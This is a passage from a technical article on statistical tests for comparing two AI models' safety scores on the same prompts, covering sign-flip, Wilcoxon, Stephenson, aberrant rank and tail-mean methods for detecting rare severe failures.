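In many safety comparisons, B is worse on k prompts and the models tie on all the others. Reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the k nonzero differences matter, and their signs have 2^k equally likely patterns. The observed pattern has every sign positive. Turning any of them negative lowers the count of positive differences, the rank total and the mean. Only one pattern is therefore as extreme as the observed one, and the sign test, McNemar's exact test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign-flip test on the mean all give

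p = 1/2^k.

This formula doesn't depend on the sizes of the differences or the number of prompts. Three failures give p = 1/8 whether B was slightly rude or gave usable instructions for a weapon, and whether the evaluator ran 100 prompts or 10,000. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five failures (p = 0.031), and a two-sided test needs six because it doubles the p-value. No other statistic can give a p-value below 1/2^k, because the observed pattern is always one of the 2^k possible patterns.

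The limit is a bit lower when the other differences are small but not zero. In the running example, p can fall below 1/64 because the small differences add up to less than zero in nearly half of the patterns where all six large differences stay positive, so the total in those patterns is below 60.

### Normal approximations in small evaluations

The t-test doesn't obey the 1/2^k limit. If the k differences all have the same size and the other n − k are zero, the size cancels out of the formula and

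t = √[k(n − 1)/(n − k)],

which is close to √k when n is large. The bootstrap, another popular method, doesn't obey the limit either. It draws n pairs at random from the observed ones, with replacement, and recalculates the mean difference thousands of times. The middle 95% of those means form an interval, and the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the interval excludes zero. When every nonzero difference is positive, a resample has a mean of zero only if it happens to contain none of the k failures. With 100 pairs, the one-sided p-values are:

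| Failures by B (all other pairs tied) | Sign-flip tests | Paired t-test | Paired bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

With three failures, all by B, B is significantly worse at the 5% level under both the t-test and the bootstrap. But if each failure were equally likely to come from either model, all three would come from B one time in eight.

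These numbers are relevant to a wider disagreement about normal approximations. Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. He argues that the theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance, so the bootstrap is unnecessary except for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Bowyer and colleagues reject this approach for small evaluations. They simulated 20,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. For a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When they compared two models on the same questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried, including the bootstrap, did badly in small samples.

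Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a spread of plausible success rates and update it with the data. The simplest version ignores pairing and treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible at first. If B has six severe failures in 100 prompts and A has none, this version gives a 99.3% probability that B's failure rate is higher. Its starting assumption is strange for safety work, because it treats a 50% rate of severe failure as no less plausible than 1%. However, Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatched starting assumptions and found that the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

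When failures are rare, the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of pairs with large differences, not the total number of prompts. Three failures and 9,997 ties still give a t of about 1.73 and a p of about 0.04, so an evaluation with far more than a few hundred prompts can be too small for the approximation.

One defence of the t-test is that its false alarm rate can be close to the intended 5% across all samples. Suppose that severe differences are equally likely in either direction, all have the same size, and occur about four times per sample of 100 on average. The one-sided t-test then raises a false alarm in about 5% of samples, because many samples contain too few severe differences for it to reject the null hypothesis. But among samples with exactly three severe differences, the false alarm rate is one in eight. The exact tests keep this rate at or below 5% for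 any number of discordant pairs, but they have lower power.

The mid-p version of McNemar's test counts only half the probability of the observed result toward the p-value. If B alone fails four prompts and A alone fails none, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, which is low enough to be significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared five tests on simulated yes-or-no pairs with an expected power of 80%. Median power was 79% for the mid-p version, the bootstrap and the normal approximation to McNemar's test, and about 3 points lower for the exact test. With only a handful of failures, a result that is significant only with the mid-p adjustment is weak evidence that B is worse.

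### What guides and software recommend

Most current advice on paired evaluation is about accuracy. When scores are yes-or-no, every nonzero difference is +1 or −1, so the sign test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign-flip test on the mean are all the same as McNemar's exact test. The choice between them matters only for graded scores such as severity, and the advice on those conflicts.

Miller recommends reporting the mean difference with its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. The interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the running example it is 0.09 to 1.11, so this analysis would detect B's failures. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that also works with the mean. The library offers a sign-flip test, a bootstrap test and McNemar's test. The sign-flip test uses every pattern of sign flips for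 up to 12 prompts and a random sample of patterns for more. McNemar's test is exact below 25 discordant pairs. Every paired test comes with a bootstrap interval for the mean difference. Chandrahas warns that random sampling can't produce a p-value below 1/(number of resamples + 1), so very small p-values need more resamples.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) favors the Wilcoxon test for numerical ratings and the mid-p version of McNemar's test for yes-or-no scores. In its comparison on simulated and real evaluation data, no test was clearly best, but the Wilcoxon test and the t-test both controlled false alarms and had good power. The paper favors Wilcoxon partly because the test is slightly more cautious in small samples and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, its check for false alarms on the real data involved randomly swapping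 the two models' scores on each item. This makes the differences symmetric by construction, so the check can't reveal the false alarms that the Wilcoxon test produces when the differences are lopsided.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) automates the choice of test, recommending the t-test for continuous scores that look normal and the Wilcoxon test for scores that don't or that come from an ordered scale. The running example is far from normal, so these rules would select the Wilcoxon test, raising p from 0.01 to 0.16. This is a bad way to find severe failures, because they are the reason the data don't look normal.

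Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, gives a more careful protocol for evaluating models on software engineering. It uses the Wilcoxon test for paired scores only when the differences are suitably symmetric, and otherwise leaves the choice of test to depend on the data. It adds a bootstrap interval from resampling whole pairs and an effect size called the rank-biserial correlation, which is the positive rank total minus the negative one, divided by the sum of both. In the running example this is 585/5,050, or about 0.12. The conventional threshold for a small effect on a closely related measure is 0.147, so six of the worst possible failures would count as negligible. Ortin says such thresholds are only general guidelines and that practical importance depends on the application.

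Papers also disagree about the bootstrap. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* recommends the ordinary paired bootstrap for graded scores, although its simulations used yes-or-no scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the permutation test and a smoothed bootstrap were the only resampling methods that kept false alarms near or below the intended rate across data types and sizes. The sign-flip test is the safer choice when only a few differences are severe.

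Other guides cover comparisons of more than two models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair came out significantly different in 19% of the simulations. He recommends running one overall test first, then pairwise tests corrected for the number of pairs. For yes-or-no or otherwise non-normal scores, he suggests the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question. With only two models, the Friedman test is equivalent to a sign test, so it would miss B's failures in the running example. NIST, the US standards agency, proposes statistical models that jointly estimate the uncertainty in many AI models' benchmark scores, and illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks.

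If the evaluator cares about average severity, the sign-flip test on the mean is a reasonable default for one suspect model and a bounded severity scale. If only outputs above a threshold matter, McNemar's exact test is simpler and ignores the small differences. The evaluator should commit to one of these tests before seeing the scores. Otherwise someone could choose a test to get the result they want, such as the sign test (p = 0.31) to clear B or the t-test (p = 0.01) to condemn it.

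## Rank tests that give most weight to the largest differences

In the 1980s the statistician David Salsburg argued that standard tests are badly suited to a drug that helps a few patients a great deal and does nothing for the rest. The same problem arises with a new AI model that fails badly on a few prompts and otherwise behaves like the old one. Tests developed from Salsburg's work use ranks, as the Wilcoxon test does, but give the highest ranks much more weight.

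### A drug that helps only some patients

O'Brien (1985), in *Comparing Two Samples*, describes a Mayo Clinic trial in which 29 patients with a nerve disease received either real or sham plasma exchange. The doctors expected beforehand that the treatment might help only a minority. The rank-sum test, Wilcoxon's test for unpaired groups, gave a p-value of 0.249. But the five patients who improved most had all received the real treatment, which had a probability of 0.025 by chance. O'Brien admits that counting the top patients is somewhat ad hoc. His own more general test, which allows the treatment's effect to vary between patients, gave a p-value of 0.027.

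Salsburg's model makes the idea of a partial response precise. Let G(x) be the share of untreated patients whose response is below x. A fraction 1 − λ of treated patients respond as if untreated. The remaining fraction λ respond as if each of them had taken the best of ν random draws from the untreated responses. The share of treated patients with a response below x is then

(1 − λ)G(x) + λG(x)^ν.

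In terms of AI models, B behaves like A on most prompts, but on a fraction λ of them its output is as severe as the worst of ν outputs drawn from A's distribution.

In 1988 William Conover and Salsburg worked out the locally most powerful rank test for this model, meaning the rank test with the highest power when λ is very small. The main step is short. If g is the density of the untreated responses, the density of the treated ones is

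g(x) × {1 + λ[νG(x)^(ν−1) − 1]}.

For small λ, the evidence from a treated patient with response x therefore grows with G(x)^(ν−1). Nobody knows G(x), but if the response has rank i among all N responses, i/(N + 1) is a good estimate of it. Each treated patient then gets the score [i/(N + 1)]^(ν−1). With ν = 5 this is

[i/(N + 1)]⁴.

Among 100 responses, the highest gets a score of 0.96 and the one ranked 50th gets 0.06, so the highest counts 16 times as much, compared with twice as much in the rank-sum test. *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) describes such scores as nearly flat at first and then steeply rising, and notes that they don't lead to confidence intervals for the size of the effect.

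In a paired version of the statistical model, each pair has its own baseline, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In AI evaluation, the baseline would be how much harm the prompt invites. The effect is hard to see in paired data because most pairs have no effect, and in the rest the subtraction adds the other AI model's random variation. With λ = 0.2, ν = 50 and normally distributed responses, the differences look almost normal, with a slight skew to the right. An evaluator glancing at a histogram could easily miss that one pair in five is strongly affected.

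### Stephenson's test for pairs

W. Robert Stephenson proposed a simpler test for paired data in 1981. The evaluator chooses a group size, m, and considers every possible group of m pairs. The test statistic is the number of groups in which the difference with the largest absolute size is positive, meaning that B did worse on that prompt.

Nobody has to list the groups. Rank the n differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. The pair with rank r is the largest in a group exactly when the other m − 1 members come from the r − 1 pairs ranked below it. It therefore gets the score

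C(r − 1, m − 1),

and the statistic, T, is the sum of the scores of the positive differences. With m = 1 every pair gets a score of 1, which gives the sign test. With m = 2 the scores are 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is almost exactly the Wilcoxon test. With m = 5 they begin 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 15, 35, 70, 126.

For example, if the five differences are −1, +2, −3, +4 and +9 and m is 3, their scores are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6. These add up to 10, the number of ways to choose three pairs from five. The positive differences have scores of 0, 3 and 6, so T is 9, which means that the largest difference goes against B in nine of the ten groups of three. T is at least 9 exactly when the two largest differences are positive, whatever the other signs, so the p-value is 1/4.

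Under the null hypothesis that every difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, T has

mean = ½ C(n, m) and variance = ¼ × the sum of the squared scores.

When differences are tied, the evaluator should average the scores C(r − 1, m − 1) over the tied pairs. Averaging the ranks first would give a different result, because the scores don't increase linearly with rank.

Stephenson's scores closely resemble those of Conover and Salsburg. For m = 5 the score is (r − 1)(r − 2)(r − 3)(r − 4)/24, which is nearly proportional to the fourth power of the rank, like the Conover–Salsburg score for ν = 5. This is why *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) cites Conover and Salsburg's result in favour of Stephenson's scores. Stephenson's statistic is easier to interpret because it is the share of groups in which the largest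 difference goes against B.

### Stephenson's test on the running example

In the running example, the six severe differences have ranks 95 to 100. Suppose the 94 small differences rarely tie and their positive and negative signs are spread evenly over the ranks. The largest difference is severe in 20.4 million of the roughly 75.3 million groups of five pairs. T counts all of these groups and about half of the other 54.9 million, so it is about 47.8 million, compared with an expected 37.6 million. The standard deviation is 6.34 million, so z is 1.61 and p is about 0.054. With m = 10, z is 2.03 and p is about 0.021.

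A group of ten is more useful than a group of five because it is more likely to include a severe prompt. The table also gives p-values for the earlier variant in which one of the small negative differences is −60.

| Subset size m | Groups with at least one severe prompt | p, running example | p, one −1 replaced by −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sign test) | 6% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 (nearly Wilcoxon) | 12% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
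| 5 | 27% | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.013 | 0.12 |

These p-values, except the sign test's, use the normal approximation, which gets less accurate as m grows because a few pairs then dominate the total. Randomly reversing the signs of the differences is safer and gives p-values of about 0.02 for m = 10 and about 0.01 for m = 20.

Increasing m helps only up to a point. The pair with the largest absolute difference determines the result in a share m/n of all groups, so with 100 pairs and m = 50 it determines half of them. If that difference is negative, T can't exceed its expected value, and the p-value is at least 0.5 even if B is worse on all 99 other prompts. The last column of the table shows a milder form of this problem. The p-value falls until m = 10 and then rises because the −60 difference gets more weight as m increases.

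The statistic also measures how different the models are. With m = 10, the largest difference goes against B in 74% of the groups, compared with the 50% expected by chance. By chance alone, this share would be below about 69% in 95% of cases. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that at least 4 or 5 percentage points of the 74% reflect a real difference between the models. *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* uses Stephenson's scores to make such statements.

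### When these tests beat the mean

On the running example, the sign-flip test on the mean does slightly better than Stephenson's test with m = 10 (p = 0.011 against 0.021). The mean has an advantage because it uses the size of the gap between the small and the severe differences, which ranks ignore. With m = 10, the small difference at rank 94 gets 90% of the score of the severe difference at rank 95, although it may be a tenth of the size. If the 94 small differences were all exactly 1 in size, they would be tied, and averaging their scores would remove this problem and raise Stephenson's z from 2.03 to 2.36.

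Ignoring the gap is an advantage when it isn't informative. Stephenson's test is a better choice than the mean in several situations:

- Severity has no upper limit. When one difference is −60, the mean gives p = 0.50 and Stephenson's test with m = 10 gives 0.08. The second result is still not significant at the 5% level, but it does preserve some of the evidence from B's six failures.
- The ordinary differences are large. With +5 and −5 instead of +1 and −1, the mean gives only about 0.15, but the ranks of the severe differences stay the same, so Stephenson's test still gives about 0.02 or less.
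- The evaluator trusts the order of the differences but not their sizes. Counting the top severity level as 20 points instead of 10 changes the mean, but it leaves Stephenson's statistic unchanged as long as the differences keep their order.

All of these tests are less likely than the ordinary ones to detect that B is slightly worse on prompts in general. Suppose that B is worse on 60 prompts and better on 40, with both signs spread evenly over the ranks and no severe differences. The sign test gives p = 0.03 and the Wilcoxon test gives 0.04, but Stephenson's test gives 0.20 with m = 10 and 0.28 with m = 20. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) makes the general point for unpaired groups that the difference in means and the Wilcoxon test have the most power when the effect is the same for everyone, while Stephenson's test has more power when a few effects are very large.

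If B fails on k prompts and the models tie on all the others, Stephenson's test gives the same p-value as the standard tests, 1/2^k, for every m up to k.

When there are many ties but also some small differences, the treatment of zeros affects Stephenson's test less than the Wilcoxon test. In the earlier example with 80 zeros, the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.06 when the zeros kept their ranks. Stephenson's test with m = 10 gives p of about 0.02, because its scores still rise steeply over the remaining ranks. If the evaluator drops the zeros, m should be smaller, because a group of ten would be half of the 20 remaining pairs.

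### A case of opposite verdicts

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. In a variant of the running example, the six severe differences stay the same, but 70 of the 94 small differences are negative and 24 are positive, with both signs spread evenly over the ranks. B is then slightly better than A on most prompts and much worse on six.

In the Wilcoxon test, the ranks of the small positive differences add up to about 1,140 and those of the severe differences to 585. Their total of 1,725 is below the expected 2,525, which gives z = −2.75 and p = 0.003 in a one-sided test of whether B is better. Stephenson's test with m = 20 gives z = +1.86 and p = 0.03 in a one-sided test of whether B is worse. An evaluator could therefore report a significant result in either direction from the same 100 pairs, depending on the test used.

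Both calculations are correct. The tests have the same null hypothesis, and each would reject it in about 5% of cases if it were true. Here it is probably false, because the small differences tend to favour B and the large ones tend to favour A. Each test is sensitive to a different one of these two departures from the null hypothesis.

If someone picks two prompts at random, B is worse on the one with the larger difference 34% of the time. With 20 prompts, B is worse on the one with the largest difference 81% of the time. B becomes more likely to be worse than better on that prompt when the group grows from six prompts to seven. A user who sends a couple of prompts would probably notice an improvement, while a company that reviews the largest difference in each batch of 20 would mostly see B doing worse.

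If the small differences are all of size 1, the mean difference is +0.14 and the sign-flip test on the mean gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the evidence about average severity is inconclusive. A significant result from Stephenson's test or the Wilcoxon test doesn't establish which model is better on average. In the earlier example where the Wilcoxon test strongly favoured B despite equal averages, Stephenson's test with m = 20 would indicate that B is worse, with a p-value below 0.01.

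Someone who was ready to report a result in either direction should double both p-values, which gives 0.006 for the Wilcoxon test and about 0.06 for Stephenson's. The evidence that B is better on typical prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse on extreme ones, though the severe failures may still matter more to the decision.

### Choosing the subset size

The best m depends on how common severe failures are, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. A sensible starting point is one divided by the suspected rate of severe failures, since a random group of that size contains one such failure on average. For a rate of 6% this gives about 17, and in the running example z peaks at around m = 20. For a rate of 1% it gives 100, which would need many more than 100 pairs. Conover and Salsburg suggested the equivalent of m = 5 for drug trials, where they expected a larger share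 of patients to respond.

The evaluator has to fix m before seeing the scores. Trying m = 2, 5 and 10 and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. O'Brien doubted that people could specify such weights in advance, and warned that any choice might look like data dredging. Writing down the choice and the reason for it, such as a suspected failure rate from an earlier model, removes most of that suspicion.

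One could also choose m on part of the data and test on the rest. Rosenbaum (2012), in *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study*, discusses setting aside about 10% of a sample for such decisions, but says that a small part can't settle questions about the tails of a distribution. The difficulty is worse with rare failures. If B fails on 6% of prompts, ten prompts set aside to choose m have a 54% chance of including no failures.

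A better solution is to use several values of m and correct for having done so. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, developed a method for randomized experiments with separate treatment and control groups, including experiments divided into strata. They take the smallest p-value from several rank tests and compare it with the smallest p-values that arise when the treatment is reassigned at random. The same idea works for pairs, with random sign flips in place of reassignments:

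1. Choose the values of m in advance, for example 2, 5 and 10.
2. Reverse the signs of the differences at random, say 10,000 times, and calculate all three statistics for every set of flipped signs.
3. Turn each statistic into a p-value by finding the share of flips in which that statistic was at least as large.
4. Take the smallest of the three p-values for the real data, and do the same for each set of flipped signs.
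5. The final p-value is the share of flips whose smallest p-value is as small as the real one or smaller.

All three statistics must use the same flips because a pattern of signs that gives a high total for m = 5 usually gives a high total for m = 10 too. The simplest alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and does not account for this correlation. In the running example, the smallest of the three p-values is 0.021, so the Bonferroni correction gives 0.063. Calibrating on the same flips gives about 0.04 by a normal approximation, so only the combined test would detect B's failures at the 5% level.

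Kim and colleagues applied their method to a randomized trial of a training programme for teachers. The combined test indicated that roughly half of the trained teachers had benefited, while an unlucky choice of a single rank test would have indicated only a small minority. Kim and colleagues found that the combined test was about as informative as the best individual test, and sometimes more so. This is a good reason to prefer it when the failure rate is uncertain. When there is a well-supported guess, a single m is simpler to explain and avoids the small loss of power from the correction.

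### Adaptive and uniform signed-rank tests

Rosenbaum's adaptive test combines two statistics that give more weight to larger differences in broad steps. Noether's statistic, in the version he uses, counts positive differences only among the third of pairs with the largest absolute differences. Brown's statistic counts each positive difference in that top third twice, counts each one in the middle third once, and ignores the bottom third. The adaptive test rejects the null hypothesis if either statistic passes its cutoff, and Rosenbaum sets the two cutoffs jointly to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

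The joint calculation is exact because the counts in the top and middle thirds behave like separate sets of coin tosses. It is also less conservative than adding the two tests' false-alarm rates. In one of Rosenbaum's examples, with 250 pairs, those rates are 3.7% and 3.2%, which add up to 6.9%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9%.

Thirds are too broad for very rare failures. In the running example, the top third has 34 pairs, made up of the six severe ones, all positive, and 28 small ones, half of them positive. With 20 of the 34 differences positive, the p-value is about 0.2, and Brown's statistic does no better. Restricting Noether's count to the top eighth leaves 13 pairs, of which nine or ten are positive. Ten would give p = 0.046 and nine would give 0.13, so the result depends on the sign of one small difference. Rosenbaum cautions that large-sample theory is unreliable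 for such narrow cutoffs with only 100 pairs.

*The uniform general signed rank test and its design sensitivity* (Howard and Pimentel, 2019) describes a test that needs no fixed cutoff. The test starts with the largest absolute difference and works down, keeping a running total of the scores of the positive differences. It rejects the null hypothesis if the total ever crosses a boundary. The boundary is high enough that, if coin tosses decided the sign of each difference, the total would have at most a 5% chance of ever crossing it.

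The proof amounts to a betting game. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each difference being positive, beginning with the largest. The test rejects as soon as the stake reaches 20, even if later bets would lose most of it. If the signs are fair coin tosses, the bets neither gain nor lose money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A long run of positive signs among the largest differences makes the stake grow quickly.

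The evaluator still has to choose in advance one number that determines where in the ranking the test is most sensitive. In the simplest version, every positive difference has a score of 1. If the evaluator tunes this version to the six largest of the 100 differences, each positive sign multiplies the stake by 1.76 and each negative sign multiplies it by 0.24. Six positive signs in a row raise the stake to about 30, so the test rejects at the 5% level in the running example. Five would raise it only to about 17. If the evaluator tunes the test to the largest third instead, the multipliers are 1.40 and 0.60. Six positive signs then raise the stake to less than 8, and the evenly balanced small differences that follow would usually shrink it.

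Howard and Pimentel also give a rule for ties, which is important for coarse severity scales. Tied pairs are added to the total at the same time, each with the average of their scores, so the result doesn't depend on how the software sorted them.

### Published gains under hidden bias

Researchers developed many of these methods for observational studies, where nobody assigns the treatment at random. Rosenbaum's main example compares 344 pairs of women with ovarian cancer. In each pair, one woman received chemotherapy from a medical oncologist and the other from a gynaecological oncologist. The medical oncologists treated more intensively, and their patients averaged 16.2 weeks with side effects over five years, compared with 8.9 for the other group. The paired women were alike on 36 recorded characteristics but may have differed in ways that were not recorded.

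Rosenbaum measures such hidden bias with a number, Γ, the largest factor by which two matched patients' odds of getting the treatment may differ. If the treatment has no effect, the chance of a positive difference in a pair can then be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ) instead of one half, which is 80% when Γ = 4. A test that allows for this much bias rejects the null hypothesis only if positive differences carry well over 80% of the total weight, and adding pairs with a weaker tendency to be positive doesn't help. The largest differences often have the same sign more consistently than the rest, so tests that concentrate on them can still reject the null hypothesis when the Wilcoxon test can't.

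In the cancer data, if Γ were 1.6, the p-value for side effects in the first year could be as high as 0.128 with the Wilcoxon test but no higher than 0.004 with the adaptive test. The adaptive test also has more power in one of Rosenbaum's simulations, at 87% compared with 2% for the Wilcoxon test. That simulation has 500 pairs, a constant effect of three-quarters of a standard deviation and an allowance of Γ = 6.

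These gains don't apply directly to two models that answer identical prompts. Both models answer every prompt, so no hidden characteristic of a prompt can affect which model gets it. The relevant value is therefore Γ = 1, where the advantage usually shrinks or disappears. With 100 pairs, a constant effect of a quarter of a standard deviation and normal errors, Rosenbaum found a power of 78% for the Wilcoxon test, 72% for the adaptive test and 60% for Noether's test. These simulations gave every pair the same effect, so they are a poor guide to rare failures, but they do show that ignoring the smaller differences can reduce power when there is no hidden bias.

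Stephenson's test shows the same pattern on real data. In the ovarian cancer study, the medical oncologist's patient had the largest difference in 65% of groups of two pairs and 90% of groups of 20. But with no allowance for hidden bias, m = 2 and m = 20 both give p-values of about one in a million, and m = 5 gives the smallest. The larger groups of m = 20 do clearly better only when the test allows for bias. At Γ = 1.5, their p-value is at most 0.0002, compared with 0.051 for m = 2.

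The second, much smaller example compares DNA damage in 25 aluminium workers and 25 controls matched for age and smoking. Most of the workers had about as much damage as the controls, but the worst-affected workers had far more. Without hidden bias, m = 2 and m = 5 still give almost the same p-value (0.0076 and 0.0078). With hidden bias of up to Γ = 1.8, the upper limits on the p-value are 0.10 and 0.048. An evaluator who read only the figures for hidden bias would overestimate how much a larger m helps when comparing two models on identical prompts.

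Howard and Pimentel simulated rare effects, with no effect in 90% of pairs and a large one in the other 10%. Their uniform tests had much more power than the ordinary versions of the same tests. But Howard and Pimentel measured power with an allowance for hidden bias, and their uniform tests differed from one another mainly in large samples. The uniform tests' advantage over a well-chosen Stephenson test is unproven for a few hundred prompts and a handful of failures.

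When two models are compared on identical prompts, the closest thing to hidden bias is a judge that treats them differently. Suppose the judge flags six outputs as severe, all from B, although neither model has really failed. If the judge penalizes B's style and each false flag has a 61% chance of falling on B, the probability that all six do is just over 0.05, compared with 1/64 for an unbiased judge. Even a fairly mild bias could therefore make this result insignificant, and no choice of m can correct for it.

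## Comparing rates above a threshold and the worst outcomes

Stephenson's test gives small differences little weight but still counts them. An evaluator who cares only about severe failures can exclude small differences by either counting failures beyond a threshold or comparing the average severity of each model's worst outputs. Counting is easier to explain and, on the running example, does almost as well as the best of the earlier tests.

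### Counting severe differences

The evaluator fixes a threshold, counts the pairs in which B is worse by at least that much and those in which A is worse by at least that much, and applies the exact sign test to the two counts. With a threshold of 5 in the running example, B is severely worse on six prompts and A on none, so p = 1/64, or about 0.016. If one of the differences of −1 is changed to −60, A is severely worse on one prompt and the counts are six and one. Eight of the 128 possible patterns of signs have at least six positives, so p = 0.0625. The sign-flip test on the mean gave p = 0.50 for the same data.

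Applying the threshold to each output's score instead of to the difference gives McNemar's test, which classifies some pairs differently. With a threshold of 5 on differences, a pair in which A scores 0 and B scores 6 counts as severe, but a pair in which A scores 5 and B scores 9 doesn't. With a threshold of 8 on outputs, only the second pair counts. A threshold on outputs usually makes more sense for deciding whether to release B, but itt​reats a pair in which A scores 7 and B scores 8 as a full failure by B, even though the judge scored the two outputs almost the same.

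### The cost of a bad threshold

In the running example the threshold hardly matters because there is a wide gap between the small and the severe differences. Suppose instead that the six severe differences range from +5 to +10 and that a few of the small ones reach 3 or 4 in either direction. The p-value then depends heavily on where the threshold falls:

| Effect of the threshold | B worse | A worse | p |
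|---|---|---|---|
| Misses three of the six severe differences | 3 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Misses two of them | 4 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Catches exactly the six | 6 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Also lets in two small differences each way | 8 | 2 | 0.055 |
| Also lets in five each way | 11 | 5 | 0.105 |
| Lets in everything | 53 | 47 | 0.31 |

Each failure that falls below the threshold doubles the p-value. Setting the threshold low to avoid missing failures doesn't help much, because four small differences, split evenly between the two models, are enough to make the result insignificant at the 5% level.

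Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores raises the false alarm rate, because every threshold is another chance to find a run of positive signs among the largest differences. When the models are equally bad, an evaluator who tries every threshold that keeps 5 to 20 of the differences and reports the smallest p-value will get a result below 0.05 about 10% of the time. Reading the outputs and then setting the threshold just below B's mildest failure also raises the false alarm rate, even if the evaluator never calculates a second p-value.

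An evaluator who can't choose one threshold can name several in advance and calibrate the smallest p-value using the same random sign flips for all of them, as with several values of m in Stephenson's test. Howard and Pimentel's uniform test accounts for every possible threshold.

### The aberrant rank test

A count treats an output that barely reaches the threshold like the worst output imaginable. The aberrant rank test, which Paul Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber introduced in 2008 for randomized experiments, keeps the threshold but also uses the severity beyond it. Heng, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Power for Observational Studies of Aberrant Response*, extended it to matched data. For two models on the same prompts it works as follows:

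1. Pool the outputs of both models.
2. Give every output below the threshold a score of zero, and rank the rest from 1 for the least severe. Tied outputs all get the highest rank in their group.
3. Add up the ranks of B's outputs.
4. Swap the two models' scores within pairs at random many times. The p-value is the share of swaps in which B's total is at least as high as the real one.

This test ranks the outputs themselves, whereas the Wilcoxon signed-rank and Stephenson tests rank the paired differences. If the threshold is so low that every output passes it, the statistic is Wilcoxon's rank sum for unpaired groups.

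The test also has its own null hypothesis. When the models' scores differ on a prompt, either only B fails, only A fails, both fail but one fails worse, or neither fails. The sign-flip test's null hypothesis rules out a systematic difference of any of these kinds, while McNemar's test uses only the first two. Heng and colleagues' null hypothesis covers the first three and leaves out differences between two acceptable outputs, which is close to what a safety evaluator wants.

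The third kind of difference can matter. Suppose that on six prompts A scores 8 and B scores 10, and that no other output reaches the threshold of 8. McNemar's test finds no discordant pairs, so it provides no evidence of a difference. In the aberrant rank test, A's six outputs each have rank 6 and B's each have rank 12. Only one of the 64 ways of swapping the scores gives B a total as high as the real one, so p is 0.016.

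Severity also affects the aberrant rank test's result when both models have failures. Suppose B fails on six prompts and A fails on a different one. The count gives a p-value of 0.0625 however bad A's failure is. If no two of the seven outputs tie in severity, the aberrant rank test gives 2/128 (0.016) when A's failure is the mildest and 19/128 (0.15) when it is the most severe. In the original running example, all the failures are B's, so the test gives 1/64, like the other tests.

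Using the ranks doesn't always increase power. Heng and colleagues simulated 100 matched sets, each with one treated and three untreated people. When the treatment doubled everyone's score and the scores were normally distributed, the rank test detected the effect 100% of the time and the count 94%. But when the treatment added a constant to scores with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the count had 95% power and the rank test 78%. The second comparison includes a large allowance for hidden bias, which isn't needed when comparing two models on identical prompts.

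The reversal occurred because, with the Laplace scores, treated people were about four times as common as untreated ones, relative to group size, at every level of severity beyond the threshold. An extreme outcome was therefore no stronger evidence than a mild failure, and weighting it more only added noise. When the same constant is added to normally distributed scores, the ratio rises from 1.6 at the threshold to 12 at two standard deviations beyond it, so weighting extreme outcomes more is useful. The same reasoning applies to AI models. Ranking helps if B's failures are worse than A's as well as more numerous, but counting is better if B just has more failures of the usual kind.

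Heng and colleagues also analysed 150 Kenyan children whose mothers were 18 or younger, each matched with three children of older mothers. They asked whether stunting, which the World Health Organization defines as a height at least two standard deviations below the average for the child's age, was more common among the children of the younger mothers. Assuming no hidden bias, comparing the numbers of stunted children gave a p-value of 0.010, and the aberrant rank test gave 0.001. A test that combined the two, with a correction for using both, also gave 0.001. In the simulations, the combined test usually performed nearly as well as the better of its two components, so it is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who doesn't know whether B's failures will be unusually severe.

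### Tail means

A tail mean is the average severity of a model's worst outputs, such as its worst tenth. In finance it is called tail value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, define it for scores where higher is better. For severity, where higher is worse, the equivalent is

tail mean at share p = (1/p) × the area under the quantile curve from 1 − p to 1,

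where the quantile curve gives the severity at each percentile. With 100 outputs and p = 0.1, this is the average of the ten highest scores. The 90th percentile itself would be a poor substitute because it ignores how bad the outputs above it are. If B fails on six prompts in a hundred, its 90th percentile is an ordinary score.

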